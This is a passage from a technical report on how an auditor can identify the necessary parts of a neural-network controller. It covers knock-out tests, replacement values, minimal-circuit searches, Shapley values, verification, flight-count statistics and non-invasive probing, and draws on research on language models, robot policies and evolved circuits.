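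The training settings also give an auditor a clue. Many training procedures add a penalty on large weights, which would slowly pull the 3 and −2 in the example towards about a half each. Knocking out either unit would then halve the output instead of reversing it. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also discourages co-adaptation because each unit has to be useful in many combinations. If the drone's developers used neither method, the auditor has more reason to test units in pairs. Either way, the auditor can only find out how much the drone's 100 units correct each other by measuring it.

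### Constants and spare attention

The best evidence on parts that do internal bookkeeping comes from transformers, the networks behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers called activations for each token at every layer. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head divides its attention among the tokens it can read, then adds up their contributions, called values, in proportion to the attention each receives.

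A head's attention shares must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to collect must still put its attention somewhere. In many language models, most of it goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2025 papers on the sink's purpose. Gu and colleagues found that the first token received more than 30% of the attention on average in over 90% of the heads in several models. Its value was small, so reading it added little to the result. Barbero and colleagues argue that the sink makes some heads nearly inactive, which slows the blending of different tokens' information in deep networks that read long texts.

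Sinks often occur at tokens with a few enormous activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, they found that at most four of the about 40,000 activations in a layer were massive. They replaced these with zero, then with their average values, at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

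| Replacement value | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. The model depends on the massive activations but not on their varying with the input, so they act as constants. An auditor can recognise such a constant, like the drone unit's steady 0.8, by comparing the effects of the two replacements.

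Sun and colleagues also tested what the constants are for by training models with extra attention inputs designed to supply a constant. These models did not develop massive activations. This is stronger evidence of purpose than a knock-out, because it shows that massive activations become unnecessary when the network has another source for the constant. The researchers also found similar constants in vision transformers, which process images.

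Some massive activations can be traced to individual weights. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that removing a single weight could raise a language model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reported that zeroing the weights Yu and colleagues had identified in OLMo-1B raised the model's perplexity 3,663-fold. In the same model, nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes on each of 1,000 text samples.

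Size alone is a poor guide to such weights. When Subramanian and colleagues chose weights in five other models by size, zeroing them had no measurable effect. An auditor should instead look for a weight that produces an unusually large activation, then test it by zeroing it.

Subramanian and colleagues also trained only the largest weights in OLMo-1B while freezing the rest. When they trained 4,096 of these weights, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 60.65% to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised it to 64.18%. They conclude that the largest weights depend on their relations with the rest of the network, which would be a form of co-adaptation. Alternatively, a training step of ordinary size may be too large for such influential weights.

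Not all models depend on these constants. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that zeroing massive activations made some models much worse and hardly affected others, and it found no clear indicator of which models would get worse. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) masked neurons step by step in two models that combine images and text. One collapsed at step 5 and the other at around step 1,200.

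The constants may also reduce performance. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to a single layer and finds that the affected token then stays much the same whatever the input. Reducing this rigidity improved performance on several tasks. A part can therefore be necessary, in that zeroing it is disastrous, even if modifying it would improve performance.

### Bookkeeping in robot policies

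Some robot controllers also use transformers, including vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *VLA Knows Its Limits*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the policy π0.5 gives unusually high attention to the first language token in every layer. They judged this attention sink largely redundant, partly because masking all the language tokens might reduce success only slightly.

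Zheng and colleagues ran removal experiments on one trained version of π0.5, using five simulated kitchen tasks with 50 attempts each. They mainly studied the first and last actions in each plan, but they also tested a marker at the start of the policy's input. Like a language model's sink, this marker receives much of the attention and has a small value. Replacing its value with one recorded during a different observation left the number of successes at 107 out of 250 and barely changed the planned movements. Setting the value to zero changed the movements far more, so the marker supplies something close to a constant.

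Yet removing this constant raised successes from 107 to 140. In a second run, the gain was 6 percentage points from a baseline of 114, and halving the constant gave nearly the same improvement. The benefit varied by task. Successes at closing a fridge rose from 19 to 33, while those at moving an object from counter to cabinet stayed at 32.

By this report's definition, the marker's value was not necessary for success, even though it influenced the movements. The cause of the gain is unknown, and its size is uncertain because two runs of the unchanged policy differ on 7 to 11% of attempts. The marker seemed to set the scale of the movements in this version of the policy, since changing the marker's size changed the size of the movements, but a second version did not show that relation.

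The same experiments give a reason not to use attention to find necessary parts. The policy plans 50 actions at a time and carries out the first five before planning again. Wang and colleagues noticed extra attention on the first and last of the 50 and suggested that these two keep successive plans consistent. Zheng and colleagues found that the two together received 5.4% of the attention among the planned actions, compared with 4% if it were evenly spread, and that most of the excess came from the way the network encodes position. Masking both or zeroing their values changed success by less than 4 percentage points. Replacing the values of two other early actions with mismatched ones lowered success by 28.4 points, but doing the same to the first and last actions lowered it by only 3 to 7 points. Part of this difference may be because the robot carries out both of the early actions but never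 reaches the last of the 50.

Some robot policies also appear to have parts with outsized effects. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that zeroing single features (patterns of activity that a second network extracts) in the part of π0.5 that generates actions could cause nearly total failure. Removing 16 random features at once from the part that processes images and language did much less damage. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) similarly finds that corrupting a few selected weights was disastrous, while corrupting hundreds of random ones was harmless. Neither result shows whether the critical parts hold constants. To find out, an auditor would have to compare the effect of setting a part's activity to zero with the effect of setting it to its average.

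Removal experiments have shown that a robot controller contained a part that held a constant, but the clearest evidence so far that losing a constant can be catastrophic comes from language models. The imaginary drone's network is simpler and has no attention heads, so it cannot have an attention sink. Each unit in this kind of network normally has its own adjustable constant, so there is less need for a whole unit to supply one, though training may still produce such a unit.

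### Selection can also reduce the number of necessary parts

The effects described so far add to an auditor's list of necessary parts, but Thompson described one that could shorten it. In searches like his, circuits can evolve to be relatively unaffected by mutations, and he suggested that this might be why his tone circuit needed only 32 of its 100 cells.

A rough calculation shows how this could work. Each mutated offspring in his search had an average of 2.7 flipped bits. Suppose that every bit in a necessary cell matters, that no other bit does, and that the necessary cells make up a fraction f of the circuit. The chance that an offspring escapes harm is about

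$$P \approx e^{-2.7f}$$

This gives 42% for a circuit with 32 necessary cells and 18% for one with 64. If the two circuits had the same score, the smaller one would still leave more than twice as many undamaged offspring. Over many generations its descendants would tend to take over, although the score contains no reward for using fewer cells.

Thompson offered this as a conjecture and did not test it on the tone circuit. He noted that the effect is significant only under particular, though common, conditions. A direct test would repeat the search at different mutation rates, holding performance equal, and count the necessary cells each time. If he was right, higher mutation rates should produce smaller cores. Ordinary gradient training does not flip random bits in a finished design, so this explanation does not apply directly to the drone's network.

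Resistance to mutation can also make an audit harder. Thompson mentions that some ways of encoding a circuit may produce one that degrades gradually when hardware fails. One way to achieve this is to have spare parts that can do the same job. Knocking out any one of them then does little, so an auditor who tests parts one at a time may record none as necessary even though the controller needs the group. Dependence without improvement also starts with spare parts, because each one can hide faults in the others until the controller needs them all.

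## Finding necessary parts by switching them off in a copy

An auditor who works on a copy of the drone's network can switch off any unit as often as needed. Some units may be spares for others, so the auditor also has to switch off combinations of units, and these tests take most of the effort.

### The procedure

For the drone, the steps are:

1. Copy the controller. Feed the copy and the original the same recorded sensor readings and check that their motor commands agree.
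2. Choose the parts. The 100 hidden units are the obvious choice, but connections are worth testing too. In Fakhar and Hilgetag's game player, the most damaging single cut was to a connection of a neuron that seemed unimportant as a whole.
3. Choose the replacement value: zero, the part's average output, or a value recorded during another run.
4. Knock out one part and leave the rest of the controller alone.
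5. Fly the altered copy in the simulator and measure the chosen behaviour, using the same starting positions and gusts as for the intact copy.
6. Restore the part and move on to the next. After the last one, repeat the test with combinations of parts.

Output units need extra care in step 4 because, in a network with feedback, a motor unit both drives a motor and sends its signal back to other units. Silencing the unit completely would stop the motor, so the test couldn't show whether the feedback matters. In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin cut only the motor neurons' links to the rest of the network and left the motors working.

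The flights in step 5 must also be long enough for delayed effects to appear. In *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin evolved agents for a counting task that requires memory, and some of them counted over very long periods. A knock-out that damages such a memory might have no visible effect until the count ends.

### What to put in the part's place

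Suppose one of the drone's units outputs 0 while the drone is level and 1 while it is tilted, and the drone spends half its time in each state. If the auditor replaces the output with zero, the units that read it always receive the signal for level flight. If the auditor uses the average, they receive 0.5, which never occurs in flight, so their response is unknown. If the auditor uses a recording from another flight, they receive realistic values that often don't match the drone's current state.

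The recording must not carry information about the current flight. If every simulated flight begins with the same climb, a recording from the first second of one flight will fit the first second of any other. The auditor can avoid this by starting the recording at a random point.

In the six-part toy network, v₆ always outputs 0. Holding it at 1 makes every output wrong, which wrongly suggests that v₆ is necessary. Using the value v₆ has on another input avoids this mistake, because that value is also 0 and the network keeps working. The same test still identifies each of the other five parts as necessary, because giving a part its value from one of the three other inputs, chosen at random, makes the output wrong two times in three.

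Researchers who scored neurons in evolved controllers by knocking them out in groups found that the scores, and the accuracy of predictions based on them, depended strongly on how they disrupted a neuron's activity. They then tried a graded disruption, treating a neuron's output as a message sent over a noisy line and varying the noise from very strong to almost none. With less noise, the predictions became more accurate and the scores approached limiting values, which the researchers took to reflect each neuron's importance in the intact controller.

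One likely reason is that a complete knock-out removes the part's contribution and also puts the rest of the network into states that never occur in normal operation. A slight disturbance largely avoids the second effect, but it can't show whether the drone would fly without the unit. For that, the auditor still needs a complete knock-out, preferably repeated with each of the three replacement values. If the drone fails with all three, the verdict doesn't depend on which value the auditor chose. If it fails only with zero, the unit probably supplies a constant.

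### Five necessary parts where one would do

The toy network also shows how misleading a correct list of necessary parts can be. Its output should equal x₂. Part v₁ passes on x₂, v₂ and v₃ each pass on x₁, v₄ and v₅ each compute x₁⊕x₂, and v₆ is always 0. Replacing any one of the first five parts with zero makes half of the outputs wrong, so those five are necessary. Yet v₁ alone produces the right output when the other five parts are set to zero.

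Both statements are true because the other four parts cancel in pairs. Switching off v₂ alone spoils the output because nothing then cancels v₃, but switching off both leaves the output unchanged.

Hadad and colleagues use the network to separate four meanings of a "minimal" circuit. A circuit is faithful here if it gives the right output for all four input combinations while every part outside it is set to zero.

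| Notion | A faithful circuit in which | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one part breaks it | all six parts |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer parts | {v₁} |

Each notion is stricter than the one above it. (Hadad and colleagues give the first five parts as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. By their own definition it is locally minimal too, since removing any of the five breaks it.)

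Of the 64 possible subsets of the six parts, 16 are faithful. No part belongs to all 16, since {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} are both faithful and share no parts. An auditor who finds one small faithful circuit has therefore not found the only way the network can produce its output, and has not shown that the parts outside that circuit are unnecessary in the full network.

The same thing can happen in networks of ordinary artificial neurons. Hadad and colleagues describe one with three hidden units. Two output x when x is positive, and the third always outputs x. The network adds the first unit, subtracts the second and adds the third, so its output is x. Removing any one unit makes the output wrong for positive x, but removing the first two together leaves it right. They extend this to an infinite family of networks by adding more cancelling pairs.

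### How many checks a search needs

A large network has too many subsets to test them all, so a search can test only some of them. Hadad and colleagues compare three methods that start with the whole network and remove parts. A check is one test of whether the remaining circuit is still faithful.

A greedy search works much like Thompson's clamping search. It goes through the parts once and keeps every removal that leaves the circuit faithful. An exhaustive search repeats the greedy pass until a pass removes nothing. A binary search puts the parts in a fixed order and removes the first half. If that breaks the circuit, it tries removing fewer parts from the start of the order, and otherwise more, until it finds a point where removing one more part breaks the circuit.

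| Search | Most checks for n parts | For 100 parts | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | about log₂ n | 7 | ends at a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Greedy | n | 100 | passes through a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Exhaustive | n(n+1)/2 | 5,050 | ends at a locally minimal circuit |

On the toy network, a binary search that starts from v₁ stops after two checks with all six parts still in place. A greedy search that starts from v₆ can remove only v₆ and ends with five parts after six checks. An exhaustive search uses five more checks to confirm those five. None of the three searches finds {v₁}, because each would have to pass through a circuit that gives wrong outputs to reach it.

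The order of removal can also change which circuit the search finds. In this example, a greedy search that starts from v₁ instead still keeps v₁ to v₅ and removes v₆, but in other networks different orders can lead to different circuits. Hadad and colleagues work backwards from the last layers in their experiments. An auditor who runs the search in several orders can see which parts appear in every resulting circuit.

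### Why single knock-outs miss spare parts

Cancelling parts make too many parts look necessary in single knock-outs, while spare parts make too few look necessary. Suppose that a controller works if it has part C and at least one of A and B. Knocking out C stops it, so C scores 1. Knocking out only A or only B doesn't stop it, because the other takes over, so both score 0. An auditor who trusted these scores might conclude that A and B could both be removed, but the controller would fail without at least one of them.

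A greedy search does better because it leaves A off while it tests B. It removes A, finds that it can no longer remove B or C, and ends with {B, C}. If it tests the parts in reverse order, it ends with {A, C}. Both results are subset-minimal, whereas a greedy search on the toy network gave a result that was not.

Greedy search does better here because adding a part to a working set never stops the set from working. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test with this property monotonic, and they prove that greedy search with such a test always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. The toy network lacks this property because {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not.

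They also use blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal breaks the controller, to look for the smallest circuit. In the example, the minimal blocking sets are {C} and {A, B}. If the test is monotonic, the smallest set that includes at least one part from every blocking set is the smallest faithful circuit, which here is {A, C} or {B, C}. If only some of the blocking sets are known, the calculation still gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. The blocking sets are probably the most useful result for an audit record, since they show which combinations of losses break the controller.

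Another approach gives every part a share of the credit. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a part's average contribution when the parts join the controller in a random order:

$$\gamma_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(S_i(R)\cup\{i\})-v(S_i(R))\big]$$

Here R runs over all n! orders, Sᵢ(R) is the set of parts that come before part i in order R, and v is the score with only the listed parts working. Three parts can join in six orders. The controller starts to work when C joins in ABC, BAC, ACB and BCA, when A joins in CAB, and when B joins in CBA. The Shapley values are therefore 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C.

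The values show that A and B matter, but not that they can replace each other. Fakhar and Hilgetag measure this with an interaction score, which is the Shapley value of two parts treated as one, minus each part's value when the other is missing. Treated as one part, A and B have a value of 1/2, because the controller needs both the combined part and C. Each also has a value of 1/2 when the other is missing. The score is therefore 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/2, and a negative score indicates overlap. For A and C the score is +1/2, because they achieve more together than apart.

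### Contribution analysis of evolved agents

Much of the work on multiple knock-outs comes from neuroscientists who evolved simple simulated animals. Ruppin (2001) argued that such agents could help researchers develop new tools for analysing nervous systems, and he and his colleagues used them in this way. Their first tool, later called functional contribution analysis, tries to predict how well a network will perform after any combination of knock-outs. The prediction is

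$$\text{performance}\approx f\Big(\sum_i c_i m_i\Big)$$

where mᵢ is 1 if neuron i is intact and 0 if not, cᵢ is its contribution, and f is a curve that never falls. The algorithm starts with random contributions. It fits the best curve for those contributions, then adjusts the contributions to suit the curve, and repeats the two steps until the prediction error stops shrinking.

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues first tested the method on a network of ten neurons that they had designed to be hard to analyse. They trained the method on 64 of the 1,024 combinations of knock-outs. Its predictions for 230 test combinations correlated with actual performance at 0.9978. Knocking out one neuron at a time missed three neurons that could substitute for one another. Another method, which scored each neuron by how closely its activity followed performance, gave a high score to a neuron that had no effect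 on performance.

They then analysed three evolved controllers of agents that searched for food and navigated. Earlier work had shown that each controller contained a "command neuron" that switched the network between modes of behaviour, and this neuron had a high contribution in all three. One agent had a position sensor and did not need feedback from its motor neurons, and their contributions were near zero. The other two agents relied on this feedback for memory, and their motor neurons had high contributions. On 100 new combinations for each controller, the correlations between predicted and actual performance were 0.9999, 0.9922 and 0.9967.

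Agreement with what was already known about these networks is better evidence than the correlations. The test combinations ranged from no damage to complete destruction. A method can get a high correlation on such a mixture just by separating light damage from heavy, but an auditor mostly needs to know about light damage.

Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, examined the method more thoroughly on evolved agents. The method predicted the effects of multiple knock-outs significantly better than single knock-outs did. They also applied it to individual connections to trace a controller's main functional backbone.

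The method has two weaknesses. First, the contributions may not be unique. For the controller that needs C and either A or B, contributions of 0.5 for C and 0.25 each for A and B predict every outcome perfectly, but so do 0.4 for C and 0.3 each for A and B. Second, because the curve never falls, the method cannot represent a pair of parts where removing either one alone does harm but removing both does not, such as v₂ and v₃ in the toy network.

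Shapley values have neither weakness, because their definition gives each part exactly one value and allows any pattern of scores. The early versions needed a measured or estimated performance for every combination of knock-outs. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) introduced versions that need far fewer combinations and applied them to food-gathering controllers with up to 100 neural elements, as many as the drone has hidden units.

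Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the values for their game player from 1,000 random orders of its 19 neurons and 1,000 of its 51 connections. This gave about 70,000 different combinations of knock-outs. They tested each one in 16 games, for a total of about 1.1 million games. Their single knock-outs took 8,192 games per part, or about 570,000 in all.

Single knock-outs ranked input neurons −1 and −9 as the most important and neuron 0 as almost unimportant, but Shapley values ranked neuron 0 first, mainly because of its loop to itself. The connection from input −4 to neuron 0 had looked unimportant in the knock-outs, but it had a large negative Shapley value because it does harm when the loop is missing.

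A second measurement seemed to support the wrong ranking. Fakhar and Hilgetag also recorded how much each single knock-out changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. Parts whose loss disturbed these correlations most also tended to lower the score most, but the size of the disturbance showed no such relation to the Shapley values. The second measurement came from the same single knock-outs, so it missed the same effects.

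Shapley values are still a poor test of whether a unit is necessary. In a random order of the drone's 100 units, a given unit comes last only once in 100 orders on average, and only that case compares the intact drone with the drone missing just that unit. The other 99 cases compare drones that have already lost between 1 and 99 other units, and most of those drones would probably crash anyway. The values are more useful for choosing which pairs and groups to test directly.

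### When the rest of the controller compensates

A controller can compensate for a lost part even if its weights are frozen. The knock-out changes the inputs to other units, so their outputs change too, which may make up for some of the loss. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that their network could not learn during the experiments. Therefore, when cutting the input from −4 made up for the lost loop on neuron 0, the recovery came from existing connections.

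They think such effects may be common, because a simple pattern of connections among four neurons was enough to produce this one. Their search of all pairs of connections found many more cases, but that count is less certain because they used only 100 random orders for the pairs and chose the cut-off for a notable interaction arbitrarily.

*Analysis of fault-tolerant neurocontrol architectures* describes simulated failures of weights and neurons in a trained aircraft controller intended for an analogue chip. The processing was only partly spread across the weights, so the network tolerated some faults, but less well than it would have with an even spread. A trained controller may therefore compensate for the loss of one part but not another, so an auditor should not assume either outcome.

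A drone in flight can also compensate for a missing unit through feedback from its surroundings. Suppose one unit adds a small steady push to the left. Without it, the drone drifts right, the position error grows, and units that respond to the error push the drone back. It settles slightly off target but does not crash. An auditor who counts only failures would see the unit as unnecessary, but the drone is now using some of its ability to correct errors to offset the missing push, and may fail in a gust that it would otherwise have survived.

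To detect this, the auditor can measure the average position error as well as the failures, and test with the strongest gusts that the operating conditions allow. The auditor can also record the other units during a knock-out. If several change their output sharply while the flight looks normal, they may be compensating for the missing unit, and the auditor should test them together with it.

### What it costs on the drone

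Rare failures are expensive to count. The intact drone fails in 0.1% of flights. Suppose that the auditor wants to detect a unit whose loss doubles this to 0.2%. The usual choices are a 5% chance of a false alarm when the unit makes no difference and an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. With failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of flights needed in each arm, that is, with the intact drone and with the altered one, is

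$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}\approx 23{,}500$$

In that many flights the auditor would expect about 24 failures with the unit and 47 without it. All the knock-outs can share one set of intact flights, which gives these totals:

| What the auditor tests | Knock-outs | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | up to 7 | 190,000 |
| Each unit alone, or one greedy pass | 100 | 2.4 million |
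| Every pair of units | 4,950 | 116 million |
| Exhaustive search | up to 5,050 | 119 million |
| Every subset of units | 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³⁴ |

At ten seconds each, 2.4 million flights add up to about nine months of flying. A simulator can complete them by running many flights at once, faster than real time. With enough computers it can also test the pairs, but no computer could test every subset.

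These totals are too low to produce a reliable list of necessary units. With 100 tests and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the auditor should expect about five units to look necessary even if none is. Fakhar and Hilgetag corrected for this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. The same correction raises the drone's requirement from 23,500 flights to about 56,000 in each arm.

The auditor needs fewer flights if both drones are tested with the same gusts and sensor noise and the results are compared flight by flight. In the best case, every flight that fails with the intact drone also fails with the altered one, so each difference is an extra failure caused by the knock-out. About 7,900 matched pairs would then be enough to detect the doubling at the original 5% level. The saving is likely to be smaller in practice, because even a harmless knock-out changes the flight path slightly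 and may turn a near miss into a failure or a failure into a near miss.

A test that finds no significant difference does not show that a unit is unnecessary. If the original drone and the copy with the unit switched off each fail in 0.1% of 23,500 flights, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.06 to +0.06 percentage points. The auditor can record the unit as unnecessary if the stated tolerance is 0.1 percentage points, but not if it is 0.01.

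### Circuits certified over a range of inputs

Simulated flights can cover only a finite number of inputs. Hadad and colleagues use neural network verification to cover a continuous range. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input in a given range can produce a forbidden output. It uses limits on what each unit can output over the whole range instead of trying inputs one by one.

To compare a circuit with the full network, they join the two into one larger network that feeds both the same input. They then use the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ. A greedy search removes a part only if this proof succeeds. They ran this search on four image networks and compared it with a greedy search that checked only sample images. Both searches replaced the values of removed parts with zero.

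| Network's task | Parts | Average size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that held over the range | Average size of certified circuit | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Reading digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Reading traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Recognising objects | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

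The parts are neurons in the digit network and filters in the others (a filter detects one pattern anywhere in an image). The sampled searches took less than a second. The sampled circuits were only slightly smaller than the certified ones, but more than half of the sampled circuits failed somewhere in the range.

Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against a range of replacement values. The input stays fixed, and the parts outside the circuit may take any values they could produce together for some nearby input. Circuits found by replacing parts with zero held in 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the network, and those found by replacing parts with averages held in 33% to 63%. These figures exclude cases in which the verifier ran out of time, which were 31% of the total for the object network. The certified circuits held in every case and were of similar size. So neither zero nor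 the average is a safe stand-in for the values a part might really take.

A search that certifies both ranges at once can also avoid the trap in the toy network. Hadad and colleagues prove that the test is then monotonic, and the greedy result is subset-minimal, under two conditions. The range used for replacement values must include the range of inputs, and the parts must be able to produce together any combination of values that they can produce separately. The second condition is hard to meet because units that read the same sensors tend to vary together.

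They tried this double certification on 50 digit images and also searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which took thousands of checks per image. Some of the greedy circuits were as small as possible. One circuit had no neurons left. Its certificate was valid because the output changed so little over the small certified range that a constant was close enough. An auditor who sees a surprisingly small circuit should check whether the chosen range and tolerance require the controller to do anything.

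Each circuit in the comparison above covers only three images and a range of changes around each that people can hardly see. When Hadad and colleagues made this range five times wider for the digit network, the average certified circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and none of the sampled circuits held across the wider range.

The number of neurons needed also depends on which behaviour is being certified. At the original range, it took 12 neurons on average to certify that the correct digit kept at least half its lead over the runner-up, and 28 to certify that none of the ten outputs moved by more than 4.

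The drone's controller has 100 hidden units, more than the 72 parts in the largest of these tests, and it has to work over a wide range of positions, speeds and angles. A single certificate for the whole range might include nearly every unit. Certificates for narrower ranges, such as one for hovering and one for slow forward flight, would be more informative, but each may take a long time because exact verification is computationally hard in general.

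The certificates also apply to one output at a time. The taxiing network is the most similar to the drone, and its tolerance was about the size of the network's typical error. In flight, each motor command affects the next sensor readings, so small differences between the circuit and the full network can add up until the drone leaves the certified range. The auditor would have to show separately that this does not happen, or fly the circuit in the simulator and count the failures.

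## Finding necessary parts when none may be switched off

An auditor can't always work on a copy of the controller. Some controllers, like Thompson's tone circuit, depend on one particular chip. Others run only on a live machine, such as an engine that no simulator reproduces well, and switching off the wrong part could wreck it. Some suppliers let an auditor watch a controller and record its internal values but don't let anyone alter it.

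When no part may be switched off, the auditor has to look for the necessary ones in the intact controller. Most available methods can only rank the parts by how likely they are to be necessary.

### Tracing connections and logging activity

Tracing connections doesn't disturb the controller, because the auditor only reads its file or wiring diagram. In a software network, the auditor can safely rule out any unit with no path to the output. This rarely rules out any units in a network like the drone's, where every unit in one layer normally feeds every unit in the next. On a physical chip, tracing can also miss necessary parts, as it did in the tone circuit.

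Logging means recording each part's output during normal operation. If one of the drone's units never varies in the logged flights, the auditor can conclude without a knock-out that replacing its output with its average would not have changed those flights. However, the unit may still supply a constant or belong to a dormant mechanism.

Units that vary are harder to judge. Suppose that half of the drone's flights are gusty and that it never fails in calm air. One unit helps it cope with gusts, and this unit is active in 90% of the gusty flights and 10% of the calm ones. The logs then give these failure rates:

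| Flights | Unit active | Unit silent |
|---|---|---|
| Gusty | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| Calm | 0% | 0% |
| All | 0.18% | 0.04% |

The unit halves the failures in gusts, but it looks harmful because, over all flights, the drone fails 4.5 times as often when the unit is active. Comparing gusty flights only with other gusty flights corrects the mistake, but the auditor must know that gusts matter and have recorded them.

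Logging on a live machine can also change its behaviour. Saving the values takes time, and a short delay made Eschmann and colleagues' simulated drone bob up and down. On a chip, a probe adds an electrical load to the signal it measures. When Thompson and Layzell routed internal signals out of the tone circuit, it sometimes stopped working.

The auditor should measure the controller's behaviour with and without each probe, and discard the readings from any probe that changes the behaviour. This may discard some of the most important signals, because the controller is evidently sensitive to small changes at those points. That sensitivity is a reason to move the part being probed up the list of candidates.

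### Measuring power use and electromagnetic emissions

In the most common type of chip, power use depends on how fast the internal voltages change, so a precise recording of the supply current shows when the circuit is busy. These voltage changes also give off weak radio signals, and a small probe held over the chip can show roughly where they come from. Engineers call such unintended signals side channels.

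These measurements usually disturb the circuit very little. But to see fast changes in the current, the auditor may have to remove the capacitors that smooth the power supply, and an evolved circuit might depend on them.

A part's activity is a poor guide to whether the controller needs it. The tone circuit's power use fell to its resting level during the pulse whose length it was measuring, and an active part may contribute nothing to the output. Power readings would be even less useful for the drone's network, because the flight computer does much the same multiplications for every unit, necessary or not.

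### Varying the input, temperature and supply voltage

An auditor who may change the drone's inputs can make its target position sway by a few centimetres at a fixed rhythm and look for units that follow that rhythm. A unit that does so receives information about position, directly or indirectly, but the output may not depend on that unit. In the toy network, v₂ and v₃ both follow x₁ perfectly, but they cancel, so x₁ has no effect on the output.

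The auditor can also hold a sensor reading constant, if that is safe. This knocks out the sensor, so it can show that the controller needs the sensor, but not which internal parts use the reading.

Changing the temperature or supply voltage affects every part of a chip at once, so a drop in performance doesn't show which part caused it. Such a change is more useful for testing an explanation the auditor already has. If the auditor thinks a controller's timing depends on the delay along one connection, and can calculate how heat alters that delay, a matching change in behaviour gives the explanation only moderate support, because heat alters the other delays too.

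Some changes in operating conditions can permanently damage a chip. Richman (2026), in *Degradation Assessment of Microelectronic Devices Using Side-Channel Power Modulation Analysis*, lists temperature, voltage and ionising radiation among the stresses that degrade microelectronic devices, and warns that conventional electrical tests often lack sensitivity to early damage. A chip can therefore age during an experiment and still pass its usual test afterwards. If only one working specimen exists, the auditor should stay within the manufacturer's limits, change conditions in small steps, and return to the starting conditions after each step to check that the chip's behaviour has not changed.

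### Simulating or rebuilding the controller

An auditor can knock out parts in a simulation or a rebuilt version without touching the original. How much the results reveal about the original depends on how the auditor made that version. If a supplier allows only observation, the auditor could record sensor readings and motor commands and train a new network to imitate them. But a good imitation can have quite different parts, so knock-outs show which parts the imitation needs, not necessarily which parts the original needs. For example, Eschmann and colleagues' network of 16 hidden units imitated 1,000 other networks, so a unit in it could not correspond to one particular unit in each of them.

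A version with the same wiring and values is much better evidence, but it can still lack something physical, as Thompson and Layzell's simulation and rebuilt circuit did. If such a version fails, that still shows the original relies on something the new version lacks.

### Comparing checkpoints, ancestors and siblings

Developers often save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. If the drone's network learned between two checkpoints to recover from gusts, the auditor can compare them and list the units whose response to gusts changed most. Gradient training adjusts all the weights at every step, so many of these changes will be unrelated to the new skill. Closely spaced checkpoints help because less changes between them. The skill may also have moved to other units later in training, so the auditor should follow the listed units through to the final network.

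Sibling solutions are other controllers from the same search, or from repeated training with different random starting weights. If a sibling performs equally well and has nothing like a certain part, the task does not require that part, though the audited controller may still need it. Finding the part in every sibling is weak evidence that the task requires it, since a training method may keep producing a part that the behaviour doesn't need. The auditor has to match hidden units between siblings by what they do, because the units have no fixed order and unit 17 in one network normally has no special relation to unit 17 in another.

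Evolutionary searches can leave better evidence. Each mutated offspring differs from its parent in a few random places, and the search has already scored it. Thompson's search flipped an average of 2.7 bits per offspring, so without recombination about 18% of offspring would differ from their parent by exactly one bit. With 49 offspring in each generation, the roughly 900 generations after the circuit stopped visibly improving would have included about 8,000 of these single-bit tests, or four or five for each of the 1,800 bits.

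If the developers kept the scores, an auditor could use them to find bits where a change did harm. Flipping a bit differs slightly from a knock-out, because it may change a cell's logical rule instead of holding its output constant. The tests were also short and noisy, and recombination would leave fewer usable cases. But the differences in score arose from random changes to the controller, so they are far more informative than correlations in a log.

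### Estimating a knock-out from a slope

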